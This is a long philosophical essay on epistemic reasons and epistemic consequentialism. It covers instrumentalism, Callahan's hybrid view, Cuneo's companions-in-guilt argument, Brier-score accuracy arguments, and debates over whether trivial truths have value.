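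Worsnip also argues that goal-independent reasons shouldn't seem strange, because people experience responding to them whenever they believe strong evidence about something trivial. This shows that people can respond to evidence without a goal, but it is weaker support for the claim that they have reason to, since mistaken ways of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy, also come naturally to people.

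### How people believe things for reasons

A person can have a good reason for a belief without the belief being justified. Suppose a juror has seen conclusive fingerprint evidence of a defendant's guilt but bases the belief that he is guilty solely on his tattoos. The belief is true and well supported, but it isn't justified, because the juror doesn't base it on the fingerprints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, though this isn't sufficient.

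McGrath's objection about the rain and the picnic comes from *Basing Beliefs on Epistemic Reasons*, published in *Philosophical Issues* and dated 2026 in its most recent listing. The objection matters because, as McGrath points out, basing a belief on a reason may be part of what makes the belief justified, or makes it knowledge. If instrumentalists can't explain how people base beliefs on evidence alone, they may also have trouble explaining how people come to know things.

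Another of McGrath's examples is an estate agent who reads a client's financial statements and concludes that the client can't afford a certain house. The agent presumably read the statements to find out whether the client could afford it, so a goal explains why the agent looked. But the conclusion seems to rest only on the figures.

Instrumentalists can reply that a goal may make something a reason without being part of anyone's reasoning. A passenger who boards a bus because it goes to the station needn't think about wanting to get there. The bus's destination is their reason, and their wish to reach the station is a background condition that makes it one. Schroeder defended this distinction in *Slaves of the Passions*. Similarly, the rain could be someone's whole reason for thinking the picnic is off, and their wanting the truth about the picnic could be what makes it a reason. This is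 a good answer to anyone who objects only that people don't think about their goals when they form beliefs.

But the passenger's wish makes a difference even when they aren't thinking about it. If they decide to stay at home, the bus's destination no longer motivates them to board. A person who stops caring about the picnic, however, will still conclude from the rain that the picnic is off. So the goal that supposedly makes the rain a reason has no apparent effect on whether the person responds to it, which Worsnip also finds odd.

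An instrumentalist could accept the oddity. Someone can keep a promise because they made it, without knowing why promises are binding, and most people would still say they acted for a good reason. Russell's letter is a harder case for the instrumentalist. The biographer and the visitor read the same sentence and draw the same conclusion in the same way. If the visitor has no reason to believe it, and a justified belief must be based on a reason, then the visitor's belief isn't justified and presumably isn't knowledge. Yet the visitor seems to know which hand Russell used, since we could ask either of them to find out.

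Instrumentalists can best answer the objection by saying that a belief is justified if it is based on good evidence, whether or not that evidence gives the believer a reason with any authority. The visitor can then know that Russell was left-handed. But on this view, goals don't determine which beliefs are justified. They can explain only why it matters to have justified beliefs, which is how Sharadin came to defend instrumentalism.

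### Why evidence should bind anyone

Callahan (2023), in *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, raises the corresponding question for those who think that epistemic reasons have authority over everyone. In Callahan's example, Lee formed no opinion on climate change when he had less evidence, and he remains agnostic out of inertia now that his evidence is decisive. He doesn't care about having a reasonable belief on the subject, can't vote, never discusses it with friends, and leaves the shopping to a partner who buys green products anyway. Callahan asks why Lee still ought to believe in climate change, if indeed he ought to.

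Callahan distinguishes two usual kinds of answer. The first is that the authority comes from something independent of Lee's outlook, such as an objective norm or value. Worsnip's account, which is of this kind, applies to Lee whatever he is like, but if he keeps asking why he should care, the answer eventually becomes "You just ought to".

According to the second view, the authority comes from Lee himself, perhaps from a commitment he has deep down to following evidence. Lee would then find it hard to keep asking why, because he would already accept the answer. But he might not have such a commitment. Worse, if he were committed to believing whatever feels right, this view suggests that he really ought to do so.

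Callahan combines the two in a hybrid view, on which epistemic reasons have authority over people who are committed to following them, provided that following them is also objectively good, right or fitting. If Lee is committed to his gut feelings, he still has no obligation to trust them, because trusting them isn't objectively good. But he has no authoritative reason to believe in climate change either. Callahan accepts this and says the same about a flat-earther whose whole way of thinking supports a flat earth, concluding that no attitude this person could take to the shape of the earth would be reasonable.

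The hybrid view handles the waiting room case better than instrumentalism does. The reader doesn't care about Humphrey but may still be committed to following evidence in general, and that commitment doesn't depend on what a true belief would achieve. The view is less convincing about someone who understands the profile perfectly well but has no such commitment. It is plausible that epistemic reasons don't apply to a deeply confused person, but less plausible that a clear-headed person is exempt from them just for lacking that commitment.

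In a chapter on Kornblith, McGrath suggests that it may be a mistake to look for an answer that would satisfy Lee. We can give people a moral reason to be moral, which is that it does others good. But there seems to be no purely epistemic reason to be someone who follows the evidence, because epistemic reasons concern particular beliefs, not general habits. McGrath thinks this is nothing to worry about. The evidence gives Lee a reason to believe in climate change. He may also have practical reasons to be someone who follows the evidence, but his reason to believe in climate change doesn't come from them. Lee can still ask why he should care, but he could equally ask an instrumentalist why he should do what furthers his goals.

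### What follows for moral reasons

Many critics of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, are among those who find categorical moral reasons too strange to believe in. Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, argues against them as follows:

1. Moral and epistemic facts are so similar that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts, meaning facts about reasons for belief.
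3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.

Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. As Fletcher explains in *Uneasy Companions*, such arguments show that a subject people are unwilling to give up has the same features that make them uneasy about another subject.

The first premise needs defending, because moral and epistemic facts could share one strange feature and differ in other ways. For example, sceptics count deep disagreement about morality against moral facts. According to Lenman's review of *The Normative Web*, Cuneo replies that the two subjects are so intertwined that it would be surprising if deep disagreement affected only one. People who disagree about morality often also disagree about human nature, or about which religious beliefs are credible.

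Moral sceptics who are instrumentalists can reject the first premise, since they accept that there are facts about reasons for belief but deny that any reasons are categorical. But if a bored reader has a reason, whatever their goals, to believe a sentence about Humphrey, then some reasons are categorical, and nobody can dismiss moral reasons merely because they are categorical.

Even if there are categorical epistemic reasons, it wouldn't follow that there are any moral reasons. Worsnip's account suggests how a sceptic could accept epistemic reasons of this kind and still resist Cuneo. Propositions can merit belief and tigers can merit fear, but Worsnip denies that a basketball merits a good shot, and it is unclear whether anything merits an action in the required sense. The sceptic could then accept that a theft merits anger but deny that a thief who doesn't care has a reason not to steal.

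A sceptic could also say that epistemic facts are just ordinary facts about how probable the evidence makes something, and that no ordinary facts could play the same role for morality. That would make epistemic facts less strange than moral ones. But the sceptic would still have to explain why a fact about probability gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

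## Epistemic consequentialism

The norms of belief could also serve the goal of truth without that goal being anyone's desire. Epistemic consequentialism is the view that we should judge beliefs, or ways of forming them, by how well they promote epistemic value, meaning whatever makes beliefs better from the standpoint of inquiry alone. Its commonest version adds veritism, on which true belief is the only thing of final epistemic value and false belief the only thing of final epistemic disvalue. (Something has final value if it is good for its own sake and not just as a means.)

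Utilitarians judge an action by the pleasure and pain it causes, and the agent's indifference to both is no objection to their theory. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, opposes epistemic consequentialism but uses this comparison to show that Kelly's examples don't refute it. The goal of truth is part of the standard for judging beliefs, and the believer needn't share it. Kelly may not mind whether he is right about Humphrey, but a true belief still counts as a success and a false one as a failure. The standard can contain infinitely many goals, two for every proposition, because nobody has to have them.

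Epistemic consequentialism needs two goals per proposition, for a reason William James gave in 1896. If only gaining true beliefs counted, people could do perfectly by believing everything, including contradictions, and if only avoiding false beliefs counted, they could do perfectly by believing nothing. The review of Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2025) traces every theory of epistemic risk to the conflict between these two goals.

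### Whether the standard binds someone indifferent to truth

*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* reports Kelly's reply that whether it is instrumentally rational for him to do something depends on the goals he actually has. A theorist could work out how well Kelly's diet would serve the goal of becoming a sumo wrestler, but this wouldn't show whether Kelly is taking the means to his own ends. So someone who builds the goal of truth into the standard for rational belief no longer treats epistemic rationality as a kind of instrumental rationality.

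Kelly is right about this, and the handout suggests that consequentialists could agree and give up the instrumentalist label. But they would need a new explanation of why evidence should matter to the reader in the waiting room, who doesn't want the truth about Humphrey. It isn't enough that an epistemic standard applies to the reader, because Worsnip's "counter-epistemic" standard, which favours false beliefs, applies too, and nobody thinks the reader should care about it.

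Consequentialists could say that true belief really is good, so everyone has a reason to promote it, much as utilitarians say about pleasure. The standard would then have authority over the reader. But consequentialists would have to accept reasons that don't depend on anyone's goals, which many instrumentalists hoped to avoid. They would also have to hold that the truth about Humphrey's siblings has some value, which Grimm, among others, finds hard to believe.

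Sosa more cautiously suggests that we can judge things by a domain's values without deciding whether those values are worth pursuing. A locksmith can call a burglar's technique excellent without approving of burglary. Grimm objects that when we call a belief unjustified, we partly reproach the believer, and that people who accept the criticism seem to have a reason to reconsider the belief. A burglar who has given up burglary has no reason to improve his technique, but the reader who concludes that Humphrey had three sisters seems to have a reason to think again, even without any interest in the subject.

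Sosa's suggestion therefore leaves consequentialists in the same position as Carter and Sharadin. They have a standard that applies to everyone, but they need another source for its authority. Usefulness gives the standard some authority in most cases, but not in the waiting-room case.

### Judging a belief by how it came about

Berker divides a consequentialist theory into an account of what has final value, a ranking of things by how well they promote it, and a rule for turning the ranking into verdicts such as "justified". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* gives a similar breakdown. Veritists agree about what has value, but they can rank different things.

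Ranking single beliefs by whether they are true is the simplest choice, but it gives the wrong result about Humphrey, who was in fact the second of four children. It favors a reader who ignored the profile and correctly guessed that he had three siblings over one who trusted the profile and so formed a false belief, even though only the second reader believed sensibly.

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, first set out in 1979, ranks the processes that produce beliefs. Roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce a high enough proportion of true beliefs. Trusting profiles that look careful is presumably such a process, unlike guessing how many siblings politicians have. So the reader's belief is justified, even though it is false and the reader never wanted to know the answer.

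Goldman's theory avoids Willoughby's objection to policies that do a person no good in a particular case, because Goldman doesn't claim that the reader gains anything. But this leaves the related question of why the status of one belief should depend on how many other beliefs from the same process are true.

### Scoring credences

Consequentialists can also deal with the misleading profile by assessing a credence's expected accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, epistemic utility arguments are inspired by traditional decision theory. They replace the agent's ordinary utilities with accuracy.

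The best-known measure is the Brier penalty, which is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth. Someone with credence *x* in a proposition receives a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if it is true and *x*² if it is false. Suppose the evidence makes it 0.9 probable that Humphrey was an only child. The expected penalties for holding credence 0.9 and credence 0.5 are:

$$0.9(1-0.9)^2 + 0.1(0.9)^2 = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09$$

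$$0.9(1-0.5)^2 + 0.1(0.5)^2 = 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25$$

So 0.9 does better than 0.5. It also does better than every other credence. If the evidence supports probability *p*, the expected penalty for credence *x* works out as

$$p(1-p) + (x-p)^2$$

Only the second term depends on *x*, and it is smallest when *x* equals *p*. Any departure from the evidence is therefore penalized, whether or not the reader will ever act on the belief. Under Good's theorem, by contrast, the profile had no value for the reader, because no choice depended on it.

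The choice of measure matters. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, considers one that uses a credence's distance from the truth instead of the square of that distance. On that measure, someone with credence 0.9 in the claim about Humphrey expects a penalty of 0.18 for keeping that credence, but only 0.1 for becoming certain. Minimising the expected penalty would therefore mean becoming certain on evidence that doesn't justify certainty. Epistemic utility theorists accept only measures that are proper, meaning that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to do better than any others.

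Proper measures support arguments for some well-known norms. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and credence 0.6 that it won't. Their total Brier penalty will be 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With credence 0.5 in each, it would be 0.5. They can therefore tell, without knowing the weather, that another pair of credences would be more accurate. A more accurate alternative of this kind exists for any credences that violate the laws of probability, and only for those.

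The calculation about Humphrey, however, takes the figure of 0.9 as given. It shows that matching the evidence is the best way to be accurate, judged by that evidence, but it doesn't explain why a magazine profile supports one claim rather than another. Instrumentalists also had to take facts about evidential support for granted, so this problem isn't unique to the accuracy version. Still, the concern for accuracy explains less than it first appears to.

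### Truths that matter more and less

Levinstein imagines someone who submits an article to Wikipedia on the history of his front lawn. Every claim in it may be true, but the editors turn it down, because some truths are more worth knowing than others. Epistemic utility theorists can allow for this by multiplying the penalty for each proposition by a weight that represents its importance. With the evidence about Humphrey at 0.9, the expected penalties are:

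| Weight | Credence 0.9 | Credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.00025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if Humphrey's siblings matter a thousand times less than some other subject, 0.9 is still the best credence about them. All credences are equally good by this standard only if the weight is exactly zero. In Levinstein's formula every weight must be above zero, so that case cannot arise.

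This is a better answer to Kelly than appealing to the remote chance of winning a quiz. A tiny chance of a prize gives the reader only a tiny reason, which other considerations easily outweigh. Giving accuracy about Humphrey a tiny weight, by contrast, shrinks the penalty for every credence about him in the same proportion, so their ranking does not change. The size of the weight matters only when accuracy about Humphrey competes with something else, such as accuracy about another subject.

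But if the degree of importance makes no difference to which credence is best, it is odd that having no importance at all should make one. On this view, 0.5 is the wrong credence for the reader to have if the weight is one in a billion, but not if it is zero. Yet whether the reader should trust the profile doesn't seem to depend on whether Humphrey's siblings matter very slightly or not at all. A consequentialist can insist that every truth has a little importance, but the reader's mistake looks just as clear to people who doubt this.

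Levinstein raises a different problem, which is that importance can depend on how the world turns out. One of his examples is Lyndon Johnson, whose biographer has filled thousands of pages with details of his life. If Johnson had lost the Senate race he nearly lost, those details wouldn't have been worth knowing.

To see why this causes trouble, suppose a historian doesn't know whether a certain candidate won an election or whether he gave a certain speech. The speech would have helped him, so the two probably go together. If he won, it matters whether he gave the speech, and errors about it have a weight of 1. If he lost, the weight is 0.1. The historian's evidence supports these probabilities:

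| | Won (weight 1) | Lost (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the speech | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Didn't give it | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence makes it 0.5 probable that he gave the speech. But the expected penalty for credence *x* is now

$$0.41(1-x)^2 + 0.14x^2$$

where 0.41 is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, and 0.14 is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1. At credence 0.5 this comes to about 0.138. It is lowest at a credence of about 0.75, where it is about 0.104. The measure therefore recommends a credence well above what the evidence supports. Errors matter mainly if the candidate won, and if he won, he probably gave the speech, so the historian can reduce the expected penalty by leaning towards the speech.

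Levinstein proves that the problem extends beyond squared penalties. If a measure adds up separate penalties for each proposition, changes smoothly with the credences and always rewards being closer to the truth, it can't be proper and also let the importance of a proposition vary with other facts in this way. Giving up propriety would mean giving up the argument for obeying the laws of probability. Denying that importance varies seems implausible, since facts about particles matter partly because the world contains those particles. Theorists could stop adding up separate penalties, but nobody knows whether any other kind of measure would be proper while letting importance vary.

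Perhaps the best response is to keep importance out of the measure and use it only to decide which questions to investigate. This would fit Kelly's distinction between looking for evidence and responding to it. But a theory that leaves out importance can't claim to measure everything of epistemic value, and Levinstein illustrates the problem with a choice of jobs. Proving that one job pays more doesn't settle which to take if a person also cares about leisure. Likewise, proving that some credences are more accurate doesn't settle which are epistemically best unless accuracy, as the theory measures it, is all that counts.

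### Buying truths with a falsehood

Suppose a librarian will teach someone a thousand new truths if they first take a pill that makes them believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Accepting one false belief in exchange for a thousand true ones seems worthwhile, but the false belief would still not be rational.

Roderick Firth raised this kind of objection around 1980. In the version that Berker uses, an atheist scientist needs money from a religious organisation that funds only believers. The scientist is very bad at lying, so can get the grant only by actually believing in God. The research would produce a great many true beliefs on important subjects. Berker says that believing in God for this reason would not be epistemically rational, however many true beliefs it led to. Counting only important truths doesn't avoid the objection, since the new truths are important.

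Berker thinks the example points to a general principle: when we judge a belief in one proposition, its effects on whether we believe the truth about other propositions are irrelevant. He complains that veritists ignore the separateness of propositions, much as critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons by letting one person's gain make up for another's loss. Most people accept some trade-offs between persons, such as rescuing five people instead of one, but Berker thinks no trade-off between propositions can make a belief rational.

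Christian Piller doubts the analogy because people, unlike propositions, can have legitimate complaints about how we treat them. He concedes that Berker needn't say we owe propositions respect. Piller's point does remove one explanation of what is wrong with the scientist's belief, but a simpler one is that the research grant has no bearing on whether God exists. Worsnip's account can use that explanation directly, while a veritist has to explain why a belief that leads to so much truth isn't a good one.

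### Limits on which consequences count

Like Foley, veritists could count only what a person believes now, so beliefs the scientist acquires next year wouldn't matter. Berker finds this restriction unmotivated, since it is unclear why true beliefs should have value now but not later. It also fits badly with deliberation, because someone who spends ten minutes on a hard question is trying to get it right by the end of that time, not immediately.

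It doesn't block every trade-off either. In one of Berker's examples, someone knows that exactly one of three equally plausible propositions is false. They can't work out which, so they believe all three. They now have two true beliefs and one false one, which looks like a net gain. Even if errors count for more than truths, a longer list of propositions gives the same result.

The accuracy version handles this example well. Certainty about all three propositions has a Brier penalty of 1, because one of them is false. Credence 2/3 in each has a penalty of 1/9 + 1/9 + 4/9, or about 0.67, whichever one is false. So the person scores better by staying unsure, as Berker thinks they should.

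Hilary Greaves devised a harder case for it in 2013. Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there isn't, all ten will come out. Suppose that in each case she matches her credences about the ten to their chances:

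| Emily's credence in the child she sees | Penalty for that credence | Penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily would be more accurate overall if she denied what she sees. Counting only her present beliefs doesn't change this, because she holds all eleven credences at the same time.

Ignoring the effect of Emily's credences on the world would help. The calculation about Humphrey implicitly did this by fixing the probability at 0.9 whatever credence the reader adopted. If Emily's credences couldn't influence the children, denying that she sees a child would bring a penalty with nothing to offset it. Carr argues in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that the accuracy arguments rely on non-standard versions of expected utility and dominance, and that the standard versions don't justify the same norms.

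There may be a good reason for the non-standard version. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so it seems right that a person shouldn't get credit for changing the world to fit their beliefs. But if accuracy were just a good to bring about, like money or pleasure, it wouldn't matter how Emily's credences produced it. Veritists who refuse to give credit for such changes get the right verdict about Emily by giving up much of what made their view consequentialist.

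### Whether reliabilism escapes

Goldman's theory already has such a limit, because a process's reliability depends only on the beliefs the process produces directly. Wishing for a grant doesn't generally produce true beliefs about God, so the scientist's belief is unjustified whatever the research discovers. Berker accepts this. In *A defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2014) use reliabilism to show that consequentialism can survive Berker's criticisms.

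Berker thinks the same kind of trade-off can occur within a process. Suppose someone concludes, whenever they consider a whole number, that it isn't prime. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so this process is right almost every time. Reliabilism then seems to imply that the person is justified in believing that 7 isn't prime, because the process's success with other numbers makes up for its errors about primes.

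Goldman replied that people would mostly use such a process on small numbers, where primes are common. Berker (2015), in *Reply to Goldman*, limits the process to numbers with three to thirty digits, fewer than 2 per cent of which are prime. Goldman also said that his theory covers inborn psychological processes, not rules that people learn, so Berker stipulates that the process is inborn. A more promising reply is that relevant processes must be "content-neutral", or open to any subject matter, which this one isn't. But Goldman's original definition requires a process to accept inputs with any content, so sight and hearing wouldn't qualify either. Berker says that if outputs must be unrestricted too, almost nothing qualifies except deductive inference.

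The example is less damaging than Berker suggests, however. The number 101 is prime. Most people would be unjustified in believing that it isn't, but they could check by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Someone who can't do this but knows how rare primes are among the numbers they meet could reasonably bet that 101 isn't prime, as they could for any other number. Berker can stipulate that the person also lacks this knowledge and holds the belief only because of a quirk of the brain. The belief then does seem unjustified. But it would seem just as unjustified if the quirk never produced a false belief, in which case there would be no trade-off. The trouble seems to be that the person has no evidence, which is a different objection to reliabilism.

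In a later paper, *Is reliabilism a form of consequentialism?*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2017) argue that reliabilism is consequentialist in one sense, but not in the sense that leads to bad trade-offs. That seems the right defence. A reliabilist can care whether a process usually yields true beliefs because that is a good sign that any given belief it produces is true, without regarding truth as something to produce in quantity. But the defence is also a significant concession, since the view then no longer uses the amount of truth that beliefs promote to explain why they are justified.

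### Accepting the trade

Pettigrew accepts that consequentialism has unintuitive verdicts about these cases, but argues that our intuitions don't show it to be false. An explanation of why they might mislead us isn't hard to find. In ordinary life nobody pays us in truths for believing falsehoods, and following the evidence is nearly always the best route to accuracy, so we have learned to condemn any belief that goes against it. The *Counterfactualism Handout* also defends a norm close to epistemic consequentialism against such "epistemic bribes", starting from James's observation that some beliefs undermine themselves. (The belief that one has no beliefs, for example, is false as soon as anyone holds it.)

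Taking the librarian's pill is an action, and someone who badly wants to learn may have good reason to take it. The scientist may likewise have good reason to start attending services in the hope of coming to believe. Kelly could agree with both claims, since he thinks goals give people reasons for actions that affect what they will come to believe. But consequentialists who accept the trade must also say that the resulting belief is rational, even though the thousand truths are no evidence that 2 + 2 = 5.

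These consequentialists can also rely less on Kelly's example. Putting the goal of truth into the standard was appealing partly because it upheld the firm judgment that the profile gives the reader a reason whatever the reader wants. The judgment that Emily shouldn't deny seeing the child is at least as firm. Willoughby and Sharadin explained away the judgment about the waiting room as a habit from ordinary life, and anyone who says the same about Emily has to say why that explanation doesn't also work for the waiting room.

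## Which truths are worth having

In a 2003 essay, Ernest Sosa imagined scooping up a handful of sand at the beach and carefully counting the grains. Anyone who did this would gain a true belief, but Sosa found it hard to see any value in having it unless the person had already wanted to know the number.

The example is awkward for veritists, who think true belief is good for its own sake. It also bears on the case of the reader in the waiting room. If every truth has some value, the reader gains something by being right about Humphrey's siblings, and perhaps that is why the profile gives them a reason to believe what it says. If some truths have no value, this is probably one of them, and the reason must come from somewhere else.

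### A dilemma about dust

Grimm uses worthless truths to argue against epistemic consequentialists such as Goldman and William Alston. They have to say either that all true beliefs have epistemic value or that only some do.

Suppose that only true beliefs on interesting subjects are worth having for their own sake. Goldman's examples of uninteresting subjects include who came sixth in the women's breaststroke at the 1976 Olympics and the full name of Domenico Scarlatti's maternal grandmother. The number of specks of dust on a desk surely belongs with them. But then a belief based on the careless count in Grimm's example neither serves nor fails to serve anything of value, so nobody should be able to criticise it, yet most people would. If all true beliefs have this value, we can criticise the careless count, but a correct count is then worth having for its own sake, which Grimm finds deeply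 implausible.

In *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Berker worried that counting the specks in this example might create an interest in their number. Grimm replies that such an interest is only practical, like a wish to put off work, and so isn't the curiosity that was supposed to give truth its value. This reply is debatable, since people do get curious about pointless things once they have started on them, so a belief that forms automatically is a safer example. Suppose a bus passenger glances at a house that looks like her old dentist's and automatically believes that a dentist lives there. Her belief still seems unjustified, even though she never asked who lives there and will have forgotten the house by the next stop.

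A veritist who values only interesting truths could reply by judging the method used to form the belief. Guessing people's jobs from the fronts of their houses would produce many errors about subjects that do matter, so a reliabilist can count the belief as unjustified even if this house is of no interest. This reply gives the right verdict, but it makes whether one belief is justified depend on how the same method would perform elsewhere, which was already a puzzling feature of reliabilism.

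*Pritchard's Case for Veritism* suggests another way out by arguing that justified belief, like true belief, seems valuable for its own sake. The passenger's belief would then lack something valuable even if the truth about the house had no value. However, the value of a justified belief about dust is no easier to see than the value of a true one. Saying that we should have justified beliefs because they are good also explains little.

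Grimm's own solution, the social proposal, is that any truth might matter to somebody else. Berker points out in a handout that the same reasoning would oblige us not to crumple a stray sheet of paper, in case somebody needed a flat one.

### Truths that interest somebody

Goldman and Alston accept that phone-book truths are worthless and restrict epistemic value to truths on what Goldman calls "topics of interest". Goldman considered this a slight revision. It fits how people choose what to find out, but it makes the value of a truth depend on who is asking. The truth about Humphrey's siblings, for example, is worth having for his biographer but not for the reader in the waiting room.

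This doesn't help the instrumentalist. Being interested in a question is one of the goals that Worsnip distinguished, and the original problem was that the reader lacks it. Counting the community's interests as well would help only if somebody in the community cared about the question.

The restriction also seems to leave interests beyond criticism, so that a person fascinated by sand and bored by medicine would be right to count grains. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives a fuller account of what makes a truth significant in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), where he compares science to map-making. A map could show endless truths, and no single atlas is ideal, because which maps are worth drawing depends on what people want to do and understand. A small question becomes significant through its connections to larger practical and explanatory projects. Geneticists, for example, have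 counted the bristles on fruit flies, which sounds as dull as counting the specks on a desk, because the numbers helped them work out how animals inherit their traits.

Kitcher didn't think that all such projects are practical. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, quotes a later essay in which Kitcher says that people have sometimes pursued a question simply because it fascinated them, and that science aims to answer "the questions that matter to us". Grimm complains that this tells us little we didn't already know, and suggests that questions that are intellectually interesting in themselves are typically about why things are one way rather than another. People who notice that the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low tend to want to know what makes the difference, but they have no similar curiosity about the first number on page 12 of a phone book.

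Kitcher's account helps instrumentalists by showing that fewer truths are worthless than one might think. But when a bored technician counts the bristles on one fly and gets 23, the project explains why the bristles are worth counting, not why she should believe that there are 23 rather than 24. She should believe it because that is how many she saw, and she would have the same reason if the laboratory had cancelled the project that morning without telling her.

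### Every truth, but only a little

Michael Lynch and Jonathan Kvanvig accept the other side of Grimm's dilemma. Lynch holds that it is "prima facie good to believe even the most trivial truth", meaning that it is good unless something outweighs it, as something nearly always does. Kvanvig holds that we have a general interest in the truth, which applies to each particular truth unless other considerations override it. On their view, knowing the number of grains of sand has some value, but we ignore it because we have limited time and other things to do.

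Grimm replies that if we were attracted to truth as such, we would be surrounded by temptations. A person at a library desk could count the 53 specks of dust on it, or form new beliefs by joining pairs of existing ones with "and". Nobody is tempted to do this, even with a free afternoon. An immortal would have unlimited time, and Grimm thinks immortality would be a dreary prospect if counting dust were then worth doing.

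That last argument is weaker than it looks, because tedium is itself a reason not to count the specks. A fairer test would remove the work, say by putting a sign on the desk that gives the correct number, so that learning it takes a second. Some people will feel very slightly better off for having read the sign, others will feel they have gained nothing, and it is hard to know how to settle the disagreement. Grimm mentions a point from Marian David that supports Lynch's side, which is that religious believers usually count knowing everything as one of God's perfections. Grimm answers that what is good for God may not be good for us.

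Grimm's comparison with reading is more persuasive. Someone may want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake because it is funny and poignant. It doesn't follow that they see value in reading as such, including the small print in a Sears catalogue. Similarly, a person can want the truth about the tides for its own sake without wanting truths in general.

If Lynch is right, his principle helps one version of instrumentalism a good deal. Steglich-Petersen held that reasons for belief depend on which truths we have reason to want, and accepted that the reader has no reason to want the truth about Humphrey. Lynch's principle would give the reader a reason to want it, but a very faint one, whereas Kelly thinks the reader's reason for belief is as strong as anyone's. The principle doesn't help versions that appeal to what people actually want, since a truth can be good for the reader without the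 reader wanting it.

### More truth behind one of the doors

Sosa's sand example raises two objections to veritism that are easily confused. The first is that some truths have no value. The second is that some truths are more valuable than others even though all are equally true, so something besides truth must make the difference. Treanor (2012) argues in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* that the second objection rests on a mistake.

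Treanor imagines two doors with a truth behind each. One hides the distance in millimetres between two particular grains of sand, and the other hides the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. An inquirer would open the second door. Many philosophers conclude that inquirers want significance as well as truth.

Now put different truths behind the doors:

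- Affan has a daughter.
- Affan has a daughter and a son.

An inquirer would also prefer the second of these, but because it offers more truth, the preference doesn't show that inquirers want something besides truth. The preference for truths about stars over truths about sand might have the same explanation, in which case it would be no evidence that anything except truth matters.

Treanor argues that grammar doesn't settle how many truths a sentence contains. "Affan has a daughter and a son" may seem to contain two, joined by "and", and the sentence about stars only one. But the sentence about stars implies that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen, and that gravity makes the clouds collapse. Even "Affan has a daughter" amounts to "Affan has a child, and that child is female". Bertrand Russell likewise described "Socrates is dead" as "two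 statements rolled into one", that Socrates was alive and that he isn't now.

Nobody has shown that each door hides the same amount of truth. Treanor compares sentences to swigs from a bottle of whisky, which are a poor measure of how much whisky there was. To make the objection work, a critic would need two truths that contain the same amount of truth, one of which is better to know from the standpoint of inquiry.

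### Why counting doesn't measure truth

The argument depends on there being an amount of truth that differs from the number of truths. Treanor defends this distinction in *Truth and Epistemic Value* by comparing a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. If both are accurate, the encyclopaedia obviously contains far more truth. But if an editor joined the whole encyclopaedia into one sentence, the pamphlet would have 37 times as many sentences without containing 37 times as much truth.

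Perhaps we could rewrite both in a perfectly explicit language, with one sentence for each of the simplest facts, and count the sentences. Russell and the young Wittgenstein hoped for something like this. Treanor thinks the existence of such facts is wildly speculative, and doubts that we could translate the pamphlet even if they existed. A visitor who reads that the castle is made of sandstone doesn't learn everything about what sandstone is.

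Even with such a language, counting would fail for infinite collections. The pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopaedia does, yet both leave out infinitely many truths, and presumably the same infinite number, so the difference can't be one of number. We also can't measure truth by how much it enables people to do, because we would have to count abilities, and Treanor argues that this requires already knowing how to count truths.

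If this is right, it is also a problem for reliabilism, which counts true beliefs regardless of how much each one covers. Suppose a process gives a person nine correct beliefs about house numbers and one sweeping error about the history of the universe. The process is right nine times out of ten, but a person who wanted as much truth and as little falsehood as possible might do better without it. Treanor concludes that we don't yet know what a theory built on amounts of truth would look like.

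### Testing the argument

Treanor doesn't offer a way to measure truth, and this matters when there are a great many trivial truths. Alston's example was memorising telephone directories. A ten-digit number takes about 33 binary digits to store, so a directory of 100,000 random numbers takes about 3.3 million. The sentence about stars takes fewer than 700. By this measure the directory contains far more truth, though most inquirers would still choose the sentence about stars. Treanor would reply, fairly, that this measures the words and not their content. But then we need another reason to think that one sentence about stars contains more truth than an entire directory.

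Generality might explain why some truths are more worth having than others. The sentence about stars covers every star, while each line in the directory covers one subscriber. But generality can't be the whole explanation, because "every grain of sand on this beach weighs less than a gram" covers billions of grains and is still dull.

We can also look for the pair of truths that Treanor says the critic needs. Suppose one sealed envelope contains the fact that Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and another contains the fact that his postman was. An admirer of Russell's philosophy would open the first. The two facts have the same form. Suppose also that she already knows as much about the postman as about Russell, so that neither name adds extra information, and that neither fact will help her discover anything else. Her preference then doesn't seem to be a preference for more truth.

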